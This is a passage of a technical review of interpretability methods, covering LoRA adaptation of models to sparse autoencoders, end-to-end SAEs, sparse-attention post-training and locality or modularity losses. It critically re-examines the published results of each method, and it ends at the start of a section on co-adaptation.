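Co-training shapes a model during pretraining, so it normally needs a new training run. Another method takes much less compute. It starts with a finished model and a finished SAE, and adjusts the model to predict well with the SAE's reconstruction in place of its own activations. Chen, Engels and Tegmark introduced this method in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. It works on models with up to 27 billion parameters and removes a third to a half of the increase in cross-entropy caused by using the reconstruction. However, most of the evidence suggests that the model learns to tolerate the SAE's errors and that its features become no cleaner.

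### The procedure

1. Train an SAE on one layer of the frozen model, or download a published one.
2. Freeze the SAE and insert it, so that the later layers receive the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x.
3. Keep the model's weights frozen too, and add a small trainable update to each weight matrix.
4. Run each batch of text through the original model and through the adapted model with its SAE, and train the updates to bring the two predictions together.

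The update in step 3 is a low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA. A matrix W that used to turn x into Wx now turns it into

Wx + ABx

where A has only r columns and B only r rows. If W is 2,304 by 2,304, it has 5.3 million weights, and an adapter with r = 64 has about 295,000. The effect on the activations can still be complicated. One adapter moves its output along at most r directions, but adapters in many layers feed into one another. The resulting change in the residual stream can have an effective rank well above r, as *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out.

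Training adjusts only A and B, to minimize

KL(ŷ, y)

where y holds the original model's next-token probabilities and ŷ those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted. The target y never changes, so the adapters can't lower this loss by making the baseline worse, which is a danger when comparing separately trained models.

This objective has no sparsity term. That doesn't matter with a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents. But adapters placed before a JumpReLU SAE could improve the reconstruction by pushing more latents over their thresholds, which Karvonen describes as cheating. Chen, Engels and Tegmark therefore adapted only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE.

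### How much of the gap closes

Their main experiments used Gemma Scope, a published collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained the adapters on 15 million tokens and measured the cross-entropy increase on another million. The adapters cut this increase by between 30% and 55% in every setting they tried. The percentage reduction was largest for SAEs with a low L0, for narrower SAEs and for larger models, probably because these started with a larger increase. The choice of layer made little difference, though the reduction peaked slightly at layer 9 of the 2-billion-parameter model. Higher ranks reliably gave a lower loss, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

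To compare speed, they trained their own TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64 and added rank-64 adapters to all layers at regular checkpoints. They compared this with an end-to-end SAE, which trains on the KL divergence from the start while the model stays frozen. The table gives the hours of training each method needed to reach a given loss with the SAE inserted.

| Model | Loss | TopK SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE | TopK SAE alone |
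|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 | 243 | never |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 | never |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 | 156 | never |

The end-to-end SAEs had not fully converged after more than a week, and nobody tuned their learning rate. On Llama they eventually reached 2.67, which the adapted model never did. Adaptation is clearly faster, but it doesn't always give a better final result.

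Adaptation helped most when several SAEs were inserted at once, where errors build up from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, with published TopK SAEs at seven layers, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. With three SAEs, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45, lower than with a single SAE and no adapters. Chen, Engels and Tegmark did not test whether the circuits found this way are more faithful. The adapters also change the activations that later SAEs receive, so anyone relying on published descriptions of the latents would need to check that they still hold.

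Their estimate that adaptation is about ten million times faster than co-training is probably too high. Gemma-2-2B trained on 6 trillion tokens, and the adapters train on 15 million with up to 3% as many parameters, so they calculate 6 trillion / 15 million / 0.03 ≈ 13 million. Dividing by 0.03 inflates the speedup, because every token still needs a forward and backward pass through much of the model. Without that step, the factor is 400,000. They also assume that co-training has to start from scratch, whereas Lai and Heimersheim proposed fine-tuning GPT-2 small. Adaptation would still take far less compute under any reasonable accounting.

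### Tolerating errors or having cleaner features

Fine-tuning could improve the model's predictions with an SAE inserted by making its features easier for the SAE to separate, or by making its later layers better at using a flawed reconstruction.

In the first section's example, an L1 penalty made the SAE reconstruct a feature of strength 1 as 0.95. A later layer that reads this feature with a weight of 1 therefore gets 0.95. If an adapter raises the weight to 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053, the layer gets 1 and the prediction loss recovers completely, although neither the feature nor the dictionary has changed. An adapter could also add back the average contribution of features that the SAE tends to miss when certain latents are active.

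In the Gemma Scope experiments, all the adapters came after the SAE, so the activations entering the SAE were the same before and after adaptation. The same latents fired with the same strengths, and L0 and explained variance could not change. The entire 30% to 55% reduction therefore came from later layers tolerating the SAE's errors better.

Two further results suggest that the correction is fairly simple. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers. In the speed comparison, the adapted Gemma model reached a loss of 2.57 after 12 hours, presumably at the first checkpoint, when the SAE had completed a tenth of its training. Without adapters, even the fully trained SAE never got down to 2.59. Adapters can therefore make up for a lot of missing SAE training, so a low loss after adaptation is weak evidence of a good dictionary.

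However, the correction is unlikely to remove the whole gap. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an SAE's error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Adaptation lowered the average loss but raised it on 37% of tokens, often by a small amount.

Adapters before the SAE can change its latents, so they could make features cleaner in the TopK experiments. Chen, Engels and Tegmark ran SAEBench on Gemma-2-2B with and without the adapters and report meaningful improvements on most tests. We can check these claims against the thresholds from Chanin's audit, which used the same model.

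| Test | Without adapters | With adapters | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.128 | 0.184 | 0.083 |

None of the four changes reaches the thresholds Chanin calculated, though those were for a different SAE and are only a guide. Targeted probe perturbation improved at all seven settings that Chen, Engels and Tegmark tried, but in Chanin's tests its scores at the usual setting did not track dictionary quality. Feature absorption got slightly worse, from 0.205 to 0.210.

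They also tested steering with four latents, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. After adaptation, steering raised the likelihood of matching text by an extra 0.4 to 2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100 and hardly affected unrelated text. The gains are small, and they could arise because later layers respond more strongly to the dictionary's directions, without any change in the features.

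Another of their measurements does support the method. An adapted model could match the original's output by computing it differently, and we would then learn little about the original from its circuits. They compared the activations after the SAE with those of the original model over 500,000 tokens. Adaptation brought the two sets of activations slightly closer together, as we would expect if the adapters mostly repair errors.

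Chen, Engels and Tegmark didn't fit a fresh dictionary to the adapted model, which would be needed to find out whether its features became cleaner. This test is informative only if some adapters come before the layer being tested, since otherwise its activations are unchanged. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports such a comparison between a standard model and one trained on inputs altered to cause mistakes. At equal width and sparsity, fresh SAEs had a squared error of 1.160 on the standard model and 1.129 on the other. The 2.65% gap is many times the spread between three SAE seeds, but varying only the SAE seed doesn't test whether another training run of the model would give the same result.

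### The adapted model without its SAE

Training always runs the adapted model with the SAE, so the objective does not protect the model's performance without it. In the shrinkage example, without the SAE, the enlarged weight of 1.053 would multiply a true activation of 1 and overshoot by 5%. Chen, Engels and Tegmark tested for such damage on several benchmarks. These are the MMLU scores, in percent.

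| Model | Original, no SAE | Adapted, no SAE | Original with SAE | Adapted with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 68.8 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

They conclude that adaptation doesn't harm general capability, which is nearly right. Without the SAE, 15 of their 18 scores rose slightly. The important exception is a 1.2-point drop on the 9-billion-parameter model, about twice the standard error of the difference. They don't report the adapted model's cross-entropy without its SAE, which would measure damage more sensitively.

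Despite the reduction in cross-entropy, the smallest model still has most of its capability loss when studied through its SAE. The table shows that it lost 5.1 points when the SAE was inserted, and the adapters recovered 1.6 of them.

### Changing the dictionary and leaving the model alone

End-to-end training addresses the same gap by changing the dictionary instead of the model. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) froze GPT-2 small and trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence plus an L1 penalty, with no reconstruction term. They argued that an ordinary SAE uses its latents to represent whatever varies most in the activations, including parts that barely affect the model's output.

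Such an SAE might produce the right output through different computations in the later layers, so a second version also penalises differences between those layers' activations and their original values. The table compares SAEs with similar losses at layer 6.

| SAE | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
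| End-to-end, with later layers matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The purely end-to-end SAE needs the fewest active latents, but its activations in later layers were much further from the original ones, and two seeds gave quite different dictionaries. A dictionary trained only on the model's output can evidently match that output in many ways. The version that also matches later-layer activations was stable across seeds, and its latents scored at least as well on automated interpretability as those of an ordinary SAE. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

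*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tested how scaling an SAE's error up or down affects the model's output. Errors from ordinary SAEs changed the output about as much as a random baseline did. Errors from end-to-end SAEs had little effect up to a certain size, beyond which the effect grew rapidly. End-to-end training seems to move the error into directions that affect the model least, which lowers the loss but leaves much of the activation unexplained.

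Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with adapting the model, using a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning the SAE on 25 million tokens did slightly better than training rank-16 adapters throughout the model on the same amount of text, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a KL loss to adjust only the decoder, so the same latents stay active with the same strengths.

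Fine-tuning the SAE is better for understanding a deployed model, because an adapted model is no longer the model in use. Adapting the model may still be worthwhile when many SAEs have to work together, a case that Karvonen's comparison doesn't cover.

### Fine-tuning towards sparse attention

Fine-tuning can also make a finished model sparser internally without an SAE in the loss. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They gave each pair of tokens in each head a gate. The probability that the gate opens depends on the head's score for that pair, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the cross-entropy loss. A multiplier on that loss rises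 while the loss is above the limit and falls while it is below.

This reverses the scheme of Lomeli and colleagues, who fixed the sparsity and let the loss vary. Fixing the loss is convenient for interpretability experiments because models can easily be matched on how well they predict. The loss limits were 3.50 for GPT-2 (originally 3.48) and 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo (originally 2.25). LoRA was sufficient for OLMo, and the increase in its loss was about the same as the one Cetin and colleagues saw with their recommended activation penalty.

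Only 0.22% of the possible connections between tokens stayed active in GPT-2, and 0.44% in OLMo. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. Across tasks, the sparse models' circuits used 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Draye and colleagues also trained separate cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later layers, on the sparse GPT-2 and on the original. Accounting for 90% of a typical link between two latents took 16 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model than in the original. Both sets of transcoders passed the same quality threshold of 80%, but without full curves of loss against L0 we can't tell whether the latents became easier to find. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can simplify the connections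 between latents, which an SAE's reconstruction score would not measure.

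## Locality and modularity losses

Fine-tuning towards sparse attention simplified the connections between latents. Locality and modularity losses are also meant to simplify connections, by penalizing them based on where they go as well as how large they are.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. The prediction loss, weight decay and an L1 penalty also stay the same, so ordinary training does nothing to place neurons that work together near each other. A locality loss penalizes connections between distant neurons more heavily, and a modularity loss penalizes connections between different groups of neurons. Both losses are lower when related neurons are placed together, and researchers hope this will separate the network into parts that a person can study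 one at a time.

Reordering neurons alone does not help an SAE, which reconstructs a shuffled list of activations as well as the original. To improve the SAE's dictionary, these losses would also have to change what the neurons represent, for example by removing connections that mix unrelated features. They seem more likely to make circuits easier to find, because circuits are made of connections.

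### Clusterability

An early version of the idea comes from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treat the network as a graph, in which each neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. They score a division of the neurons into clusters X₁ to X_k by its normalized cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths at each of its neurons. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, with weights of 1 from a to c and from b to d, and weights of 0.2 from a to d and from b to c. If the clusters are {a, c} and {b, d}, links of total strength 0.4 leave each cluster and each has a volume of 2.4, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.4/2.4 ≈ 0.33.

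Gradient descent can't minimize this directly, because assigning neurons to clusters is a discrete choice. Filan and colleagues penalize the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A holds the link strengths and D holds the total link strength of each neuron. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected parts of the network. In the example the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.67 and 2, and the second falls to zero if the crossed links disappear.

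A network can also have a low n-cut merely because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. To control for this, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut of the shuffled networks. They trained ten small networks with the penalty and ten without on MNIST handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They measured each network before and after pruning 90% of its weights.

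| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalised networks had a lower n-cut than the plain ones but a higher one than their own shuffles, so the penalty had changed the sizes of the weights without arranging them into clusters. After pruning, the weights did form clusters, and seven of the ten penalised networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles, compared with four of the ten plain ones. Among pruned networks, the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%, although Filan and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as small.

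The same paper also tested a method that takes less compute and changes only the starting weights. It assigns each neuron one of ten labels at random, then multiplies weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same label by 4.6, which leaves the average size unchanged. This made fully connected networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy. Neither method worked on convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time.

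Clusterability depends only on the weights, so it does not measure whether a cluster has a recognizable function. Dropout made the fully connected networks more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights, but by the toy-model calculation it should also spread each feature over more neurons. Neurons can therefore be harder to interpret in a more clusterable network.

### Charging for distance

Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT) gives every neuron a position and charges for the length of each connection. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, motivate it by the cost of long connections in brains. The loss is

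total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ dⱼₖ |wⱼₖ|

dⱼₖ = A |xⱼ − xₖ| + y

where xⱼ and xₖ are the horizontal positions of the two neurons, y is the distance between layers, and A sets how much horizontal distance matters. The biases carry a similar penalty. With A = 0, this is an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. The published formulas apply A twice, once in the positions and once in the distance, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which version the code uses.

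Suppose neurons P and Q, at positions 0 and 1, feed neurons R and S, also at positions 0 and 1, with A = 2 and y = 0.5. R reads Q with a weight of 1, and S reads P with a weight of 1. Each connection has length 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the total cost is 5. If P and Q swap places, each connection joins neurons at the same position and has length 0.5, so the cost falls to 1. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases.

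Gradient descent will have difficulty making this exchange because halfway along the straight path between the two arrangements, all four weights are 0.5, so R and S receive the same mixture of both signals and the network can no longer separate the signals. BIMT therefore swaps neurons directly, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Every 200 steps, it ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights. It then moves each of the top few (6 or 30 in most experiments) to the position in the layer that lowers the total cost most, if any position lowers it.

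The distance penalty also removes connections that L1 would leave in place. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, one directly below R and one at the other end of the layer, and R needs a total weight of 1. L1 penalizes every way of dividing that weight equally. The distance penalty is 1.5 for an even split and 0.5 for reading only the near neuron. In a test on a simple formula, BIMT gave a sparser network and a lower test loss than L1 alone.

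The most convincing demonstrations use formulas whose structure is known in advance. When one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and the other only on x₁ and x₃, the trained network split into two parts with no visible connections between them. When the target was the distance between two points, a single active neuron in one layer closely tracked the squared distance.

On other tasks the parts were visible but harder to explain. A network trained to add two numbers modulo 59 formed three separate modules. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare them to voters in a majority vote, but a majority of three should survive the loss of one voter, and removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They also trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point on a line from one example. Its wiring became sparse, and the few neurons still active in its last block were easy to identify.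 But no single neuron determined the line's slope, which pairs of neurons encoded nonlinearly.

The layout also depends on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the addition network's starting weights changed much of its final wiring, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. A claim about the modules of one trained network therefore needs to be checked across several random seeds.

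| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared features | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula with an intermediate quantity | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Predicting points on a line | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

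With this method, one loss rose about elevenfold, though the losses stayed small in absolute terms, and the network for digits made a third more mistakes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark call the drop in performance modest and say it's unclear whether the method works on larger problems. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

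### A test with automated circuit discovery

Finding modules by eye is impractical in a large network, so a locality loss should also help automated tools. Nainani (2024) tested whether it does in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits.

Nainani found circuits by activation patching. To look for neurons that detect circles, he ran the network on an image of a 3 and an image of an 8, which looks like a 3 with its loops closed. He then copied one neuron's activation at a time from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3 and measured how close the output came to the output for the 8. The neurons that brought it closest formed the circuit. The table compares five training methods on this task. The gap is the difference between the circuit's output and the whole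 network's output, so lower is better.

| Training | Gap | Connections in circuit | Discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 13.7% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 | 4.5% | 94.3 s |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 3.7% | 94.8 s |
| L1 with distance | 1.80 | 1.8% | 94.3 s |
| L1 with distance and swaps (BIMT) | 1.27 | 1.4% | 93.8 s |

The circuits became much sparser, and most of the gain over L1 came from the distance penalty. But the procedure keeps a fixed number of neurons in each layer, and each training method gave almost the same circuit size on a second task, detecting straight lines. The column therefore mostly measures how many weights remain between those neurons. Fewer connections still make a circuit easier to read, but the smaller circuits aren't evidence that BIMT separates the circle detector from everything else.

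The gaps are also hard to compare, because they are in raw output units and penalised networks may produce smaller outputs. On images of 3s and 8s, the BIMT circuit was 97.0% accurate and the L1 circuit 96.1%, a much smaller difference than the gaps suggest. For straight lines, the gap was 1.33 with BIMT and 1.38 with L1, a difference well within the error bars. Those error bars cover only the choice of images, since Nainani trained one network per method.

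Discovery took only about 2% less time with BIMT than with no penalty, which Nainani interprets as a real speedup. However, classifying images took 1.7% longer with BIMT than with L1, even though both networks do the same arithmetic, so timing differences of this size are probably noise. The search patches every neuron whether or not its weights are zero, so sparse wiring saves no work unless the search skips dead neurons.

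Swapping neurons made training much slower and used about 1.5 times the memory. Nainani also warned, but did not test, that the sparser networks might have squeezed several features into each remaining neuron, which would make the circuits harder to understand even though they're smaller.

### Fixed clusters in larger models

Golechha and several co-authors tried a simpler loss that scales to language models. Each layer's input and output neurons go into k groups of equal size before training starts, and the clusterability C is the share of squared weight inside the groups:

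C = (Σ of w² within groups) / (Σ of w² over all weights)

total loss = prediction loss − λ ΣC

where the sum runs over the weight matrices being clustered. In the four-neuron example, C = 2/2.08 ≈ 0.96. A random matrix scores about 1/k. One version of the published formula adds the λ term instead of subtracting it, which would reward connections between groups if C has the definition above.

The groups can be arbitrary because the neurons have no fixed order, so training can decide which features go in which group. Starting from clusters found in the network's gradients gave a small advantage that disappeared during training.

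C is a ratio, so shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves it unchanged. BIMT's distance penalty falls when weights shrink, so a transformer with LayerNorms can lower it without becoming more local, by shrinking many of its weights in ways that don't change its predictions. C is worse at removing small weights, however. Its gradient on a weight between groups is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight approaches zero, while the distance penalty pushes as hard on small weights as on large ones and can drive them to zero. A matrix with high C may therefore still have thousands of tiny connections between groups.

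The first paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that the loss produced clusters with smaller, disjoint circuits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Golechha withdrew it in July 2025, saying that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports the corrected results. Its main experiments use four groups and λ = 40. Ordinary training produced little modular structure. When an algorithm divided a CIFAR-10 network into two clusters, C was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

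The finding that held up is that the loss makes circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers removed every connection that didn't contribute to recognizing it and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in models trained without the loss had 61.25% more parameters on average, so the loss made circuits about 38% smaller. Results on MNIST were similar.

They argue that the loss must have reorganized the circuits, because only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters (0.37%) connect different groups, and deleting so few could not by itself shrink the network much. But the number of deleted connections should be compared with the size of a circuit. If a clustered circuit used 0.6% of the network, the 1,024 connections could account for the whole difference in circuit size. The argument holds only if the circuits are considerably larger than that, and the average percentage increase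 does not show how large they are.

The evidence did not support the other claims. To test whether groups specialize, Golechha and colleagues switched off either a single group or all the others, and measured accuracy on each class. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one group could recognize trucks by itself, and the network failed on trucks without it. But the network trained without the modularity loss showed the same kind of specialization, so the loss had not caused it.

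The results were weaker still in language models. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia on Wikipedia text and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions. Hardly any group in Gemma specialized in a category of chemistry, with or without the loss, and the modular model performed worse. In GPT-2, a single group working alone failed on 80% of the samples, far more often than in the ordinary model. That suggests less duplication between groups, but a group that held a complete skill should manage some tasks alone. They conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They also say that overall performance did not decrease, which doesn't fit their result for Gemma.

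Circuit discovery was too slow to run on the language models, so the evidence for smaller circuits comes only from small image classifiers.

They did not fit an SAE either, but they argue that modularity should help one, because a clustered layer can hold far fewer nearly perpendicular directions. Their bound is e^(ε²n/8) directions in n dimensions, where ε sets the allowed distortion. At ε = 0.3, a layer of 3,072 neurons gets about 10¹⁵ directions, while four groups of 768 neurons get about 23,000 in total. They describe this as an exponentially smaller search for the SAE.

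Grouping a layer's weights doesn't necessarily make an SAE's task easier. A feature can activate neurons in several groups at once, and its direction then uses the whole layer, however the weights are grouped. Even if each feature stayed inside one group, the smaller number of possible directions would describe how much the layer can represent. An SAE learns its directions by gradient descent rather than by searching through the possible ones, so having fewer possibilities doesn't make its task correspondingly easier.

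### TopoLoss in vision transformers

Of the work on these losses, one study did fit SAEs. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, used a loss called TopoLoss on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens. They place the units of a layer on a two-dimensional grid and add

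α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i and the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. Deb, Deb and Murty had proposed the loss in *TopoNets* (2025) to make networks resemble brains, where nearby cells often respond to similar things.

Unlike BIMT's locality penalty, this one pulls neighbouring units towards the same weights, regardless of how far their connections reach. Neighbours with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) incur a penalty of 2, and identical neighbours incur none. A penalty that is too strong would therefore produce groups of near copies and leave the layer with fewer distinct directions. Adding the same vector to every unit's weights doesn't change the penalty, which may explain why the weights grew by 27% under the strongest penalty rather than shrinking.

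Ranka and colleagues trained ViT-S, a standard small model, on 100 ImageNet classes, applying the loss to the output weights of the attention layers. They used three seeds for each of three values of α, and all results below are averaged over seeds.

| α | Accuracy | Causal ratio | Distance on grid | SAE L0 | Dimensions for 95% of variance | Neuron selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 10.60 | 1,274 | 167 | 0.234 |
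| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 10.53 | 1,306 | 158 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 9.95 | 1,134 | 142 | 0.236 |

The causal ratio compares the effect of a class's most active units with that of random units. For each of 20 classes, the activations of the 16 units that the class activated most were copied from an image of that class into an image of another. The resulting change in the output was divided by the change from copying 16 random units, so a ratio above 1 means that the chosen units affect the output more. The ratio was 1.68 without the loss, as expected for the most active units, and 2.79 with it.

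The 16 units were hardly clustered, although the paper calls these sets of units topographic clusters. At the highest α, they were still 9.95 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.62 expected for random units. At α = 0.1, they were no closer together than without the loss (the difference was well within noise), yet the causal ratio had already risen to 2.27. Something other than clustering must have caused at least that part of the rise.

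The ratio could also have risen because random units came to matter less, for example if many had become redundant copies. Ranka and colleagues list the output changes behind the ratio only for α = 1, so we can't tell whether this happened. The statistical support is also weaker than the reported p < 0.0001 suggests, because the test treated 60 pairs of class and model as independent, although they come from only three models per setting. A paired test on the three seeds gave p = 0.082. The rise is probably real, because all three models at α = 1 had ratios of at least 2.5, but three seeds are too few to establish its size.

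At the highest α, the SAE's L0 fell by 11% and its share of dead latents rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. The paper takes this as a sign of less superposition, with reservations about accuracy. The numbers don't fit the SAE described in the main text, a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and K = 32. That SAE can have at most 32 active latents per token, so its L0 can't be the reported 1,274.

An appendix describes another SAE, with an L1 penalty and 1,536 latents, four for each of the 384 units. Its L0 was 1,304 without the loss and 1,189 with the strongest loss, close to the main results. In a smaller model with 128 units, L0 was about 445, which would be 87% of the latents if that SAE also had four per unit, or 512 in total. The main L0 figures therefore almost certainly come from an L1 SAE, though only the published code could confirm it.

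In that case about 83% of the latents were active on every token, and there were over three times as many active latents as dimensions. This dictionary did not find sparse features, and reducing its L0 to 74% of the latents doesn't help much. Its latents were also less selective than the neurons. Ranka and colleagues score selectivity from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. The neurons averaged 0.23 and the latents 0.02 to 0.03, with no latent above 0.3. The latents of a working SAE are usually more selective than neurons, so the finding that TopoLoss left latent selectivity unchanged is weak evidence about its effect on a good dictionary.

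The loss reduced accuracy by 1.6 points at α = 1, and accuracy accounts for 72% of the variation in L0 (the number of active latents) across the nine models. In the three models with the strongest loss, L0 fell by an average of 140, but their accuracy predicts all but about 23 of that drop. The right comparison would be a plain model stopped at 59.6% accuracy, which Ranka and colleagues leave for later work.

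The activations also became lower-dimensional. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell by 15%, more than L0 did, and a layer with fewer dimensions takes fewer latents to reconstruct. Ranka and colleagues respond that the two can't be the same thing, because at α = 0.1 the dimension fell while L0 rose. But that rise in L0 was not quite significant (p = 0.054). The simplest reading is that the penalty made units more alike, which slightly lowered accuracy and left less to reconstruct.

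Neuron selectivity barely changed. The share of neurons scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from one neuron to three in a layer of 384. The score measures selectivity only for the 100 image classes, so a neuron that specializes in a texture found in many classes would seem unselective. Ranka and colleagues suggest that such scores miss a real gain in how circuits are organized. The main evidence for that gain is the causal ratio, so it seems too early to conclude that the scores are missing something.

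The causal result did not replicate in a smaller four-layer model. The ratio was 1.19 without the loss and ranged from 1.11 to 1.42 with it, with no clear trend across settings. Each setting was run with only one seed.

### Where the losses have been tested

These losses have shown some benefit for finding circuits and none, so far, for dictionaries.

| Loss | Models | Effect on circuits | Effect on dictionaries |
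|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty | Small digit classifiers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Distance cost with swaps | Small fully connected networks, a two-layer transformer | Fewer connections in a digit classifier | Not measured |
| Fixed groups | Small image classifiers, GPT-2 small, Pythia, Gemma 1B | Smaller in image classifiers, not measured in language models | Not measured |
| TopoLoss | Two vision transformers | Larger causal ratio in one of the two | L0 down 11% in an SAE that was not sparse |

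Nobody appears to have fitted a dictionary to a language model trained with a locality or modularity loss. The weight-sparse language models of Gao and colleagues also had much smaller circuits, though their training didn't use distance or groups. Much of the benefit of locality losses may therefore come from having fewer nonzero weights, so any test needs a control with the same number of nonzero weights and no position penalty. In BIMT, that means setting A to zero and raising λ until the sparsity matches.

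GPT-2 small would be a reasonable model for testing a separate transcoder on each cluster, since Golechha and colleagues have already trained it with their clustering loss. If its feed-forward blocks were perfectly clustered into four groups, each group would read 192 coordinates of the residual stream, pass them through 768 neurons and write back to 192 coordinates. With the same total number of latents, the four transcoders would have a quarter as many weights as one transcoder for the whole block, and a reader would know that no latent in one group feeds another group within that layer. However, a feature spread over two groups would need a latent in each, which would raise L0. Comparing the four transcoders with a single one at equal L0, on both the clustered and the ordinary model, would show whether that happens.

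## When the decomposition tool is part of the training objective

A locality loss does not include an SAE, so an SAE fitted after training gives independent evidence of whether the loss made the model easier to decompose. Co-training adds the SAE's errors to the training loss. Training then optimizes the SAE's score directly, which makes a good score weaker evidence. Gradient descent may lower the SAE loss by separating features, as intended, or by changing the model in ways that suit the SAE without making the model any clearer, which is called co-adaptation.

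*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a recent robotics example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The experimenters found SAE latents in a robot's control network that correlated with success in a small pilot, and used them as a reward for choosing between possible movements. The chosen movements scored far higher on this reward than random choices did, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

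A model can co-adapt to one particular SAE or to the SAE loss in general. Fitting a fresh SAE reveals only the first kind of adaptation, because the fresh SAE is trained with the same loss.

### How the loss can fall without clearer features

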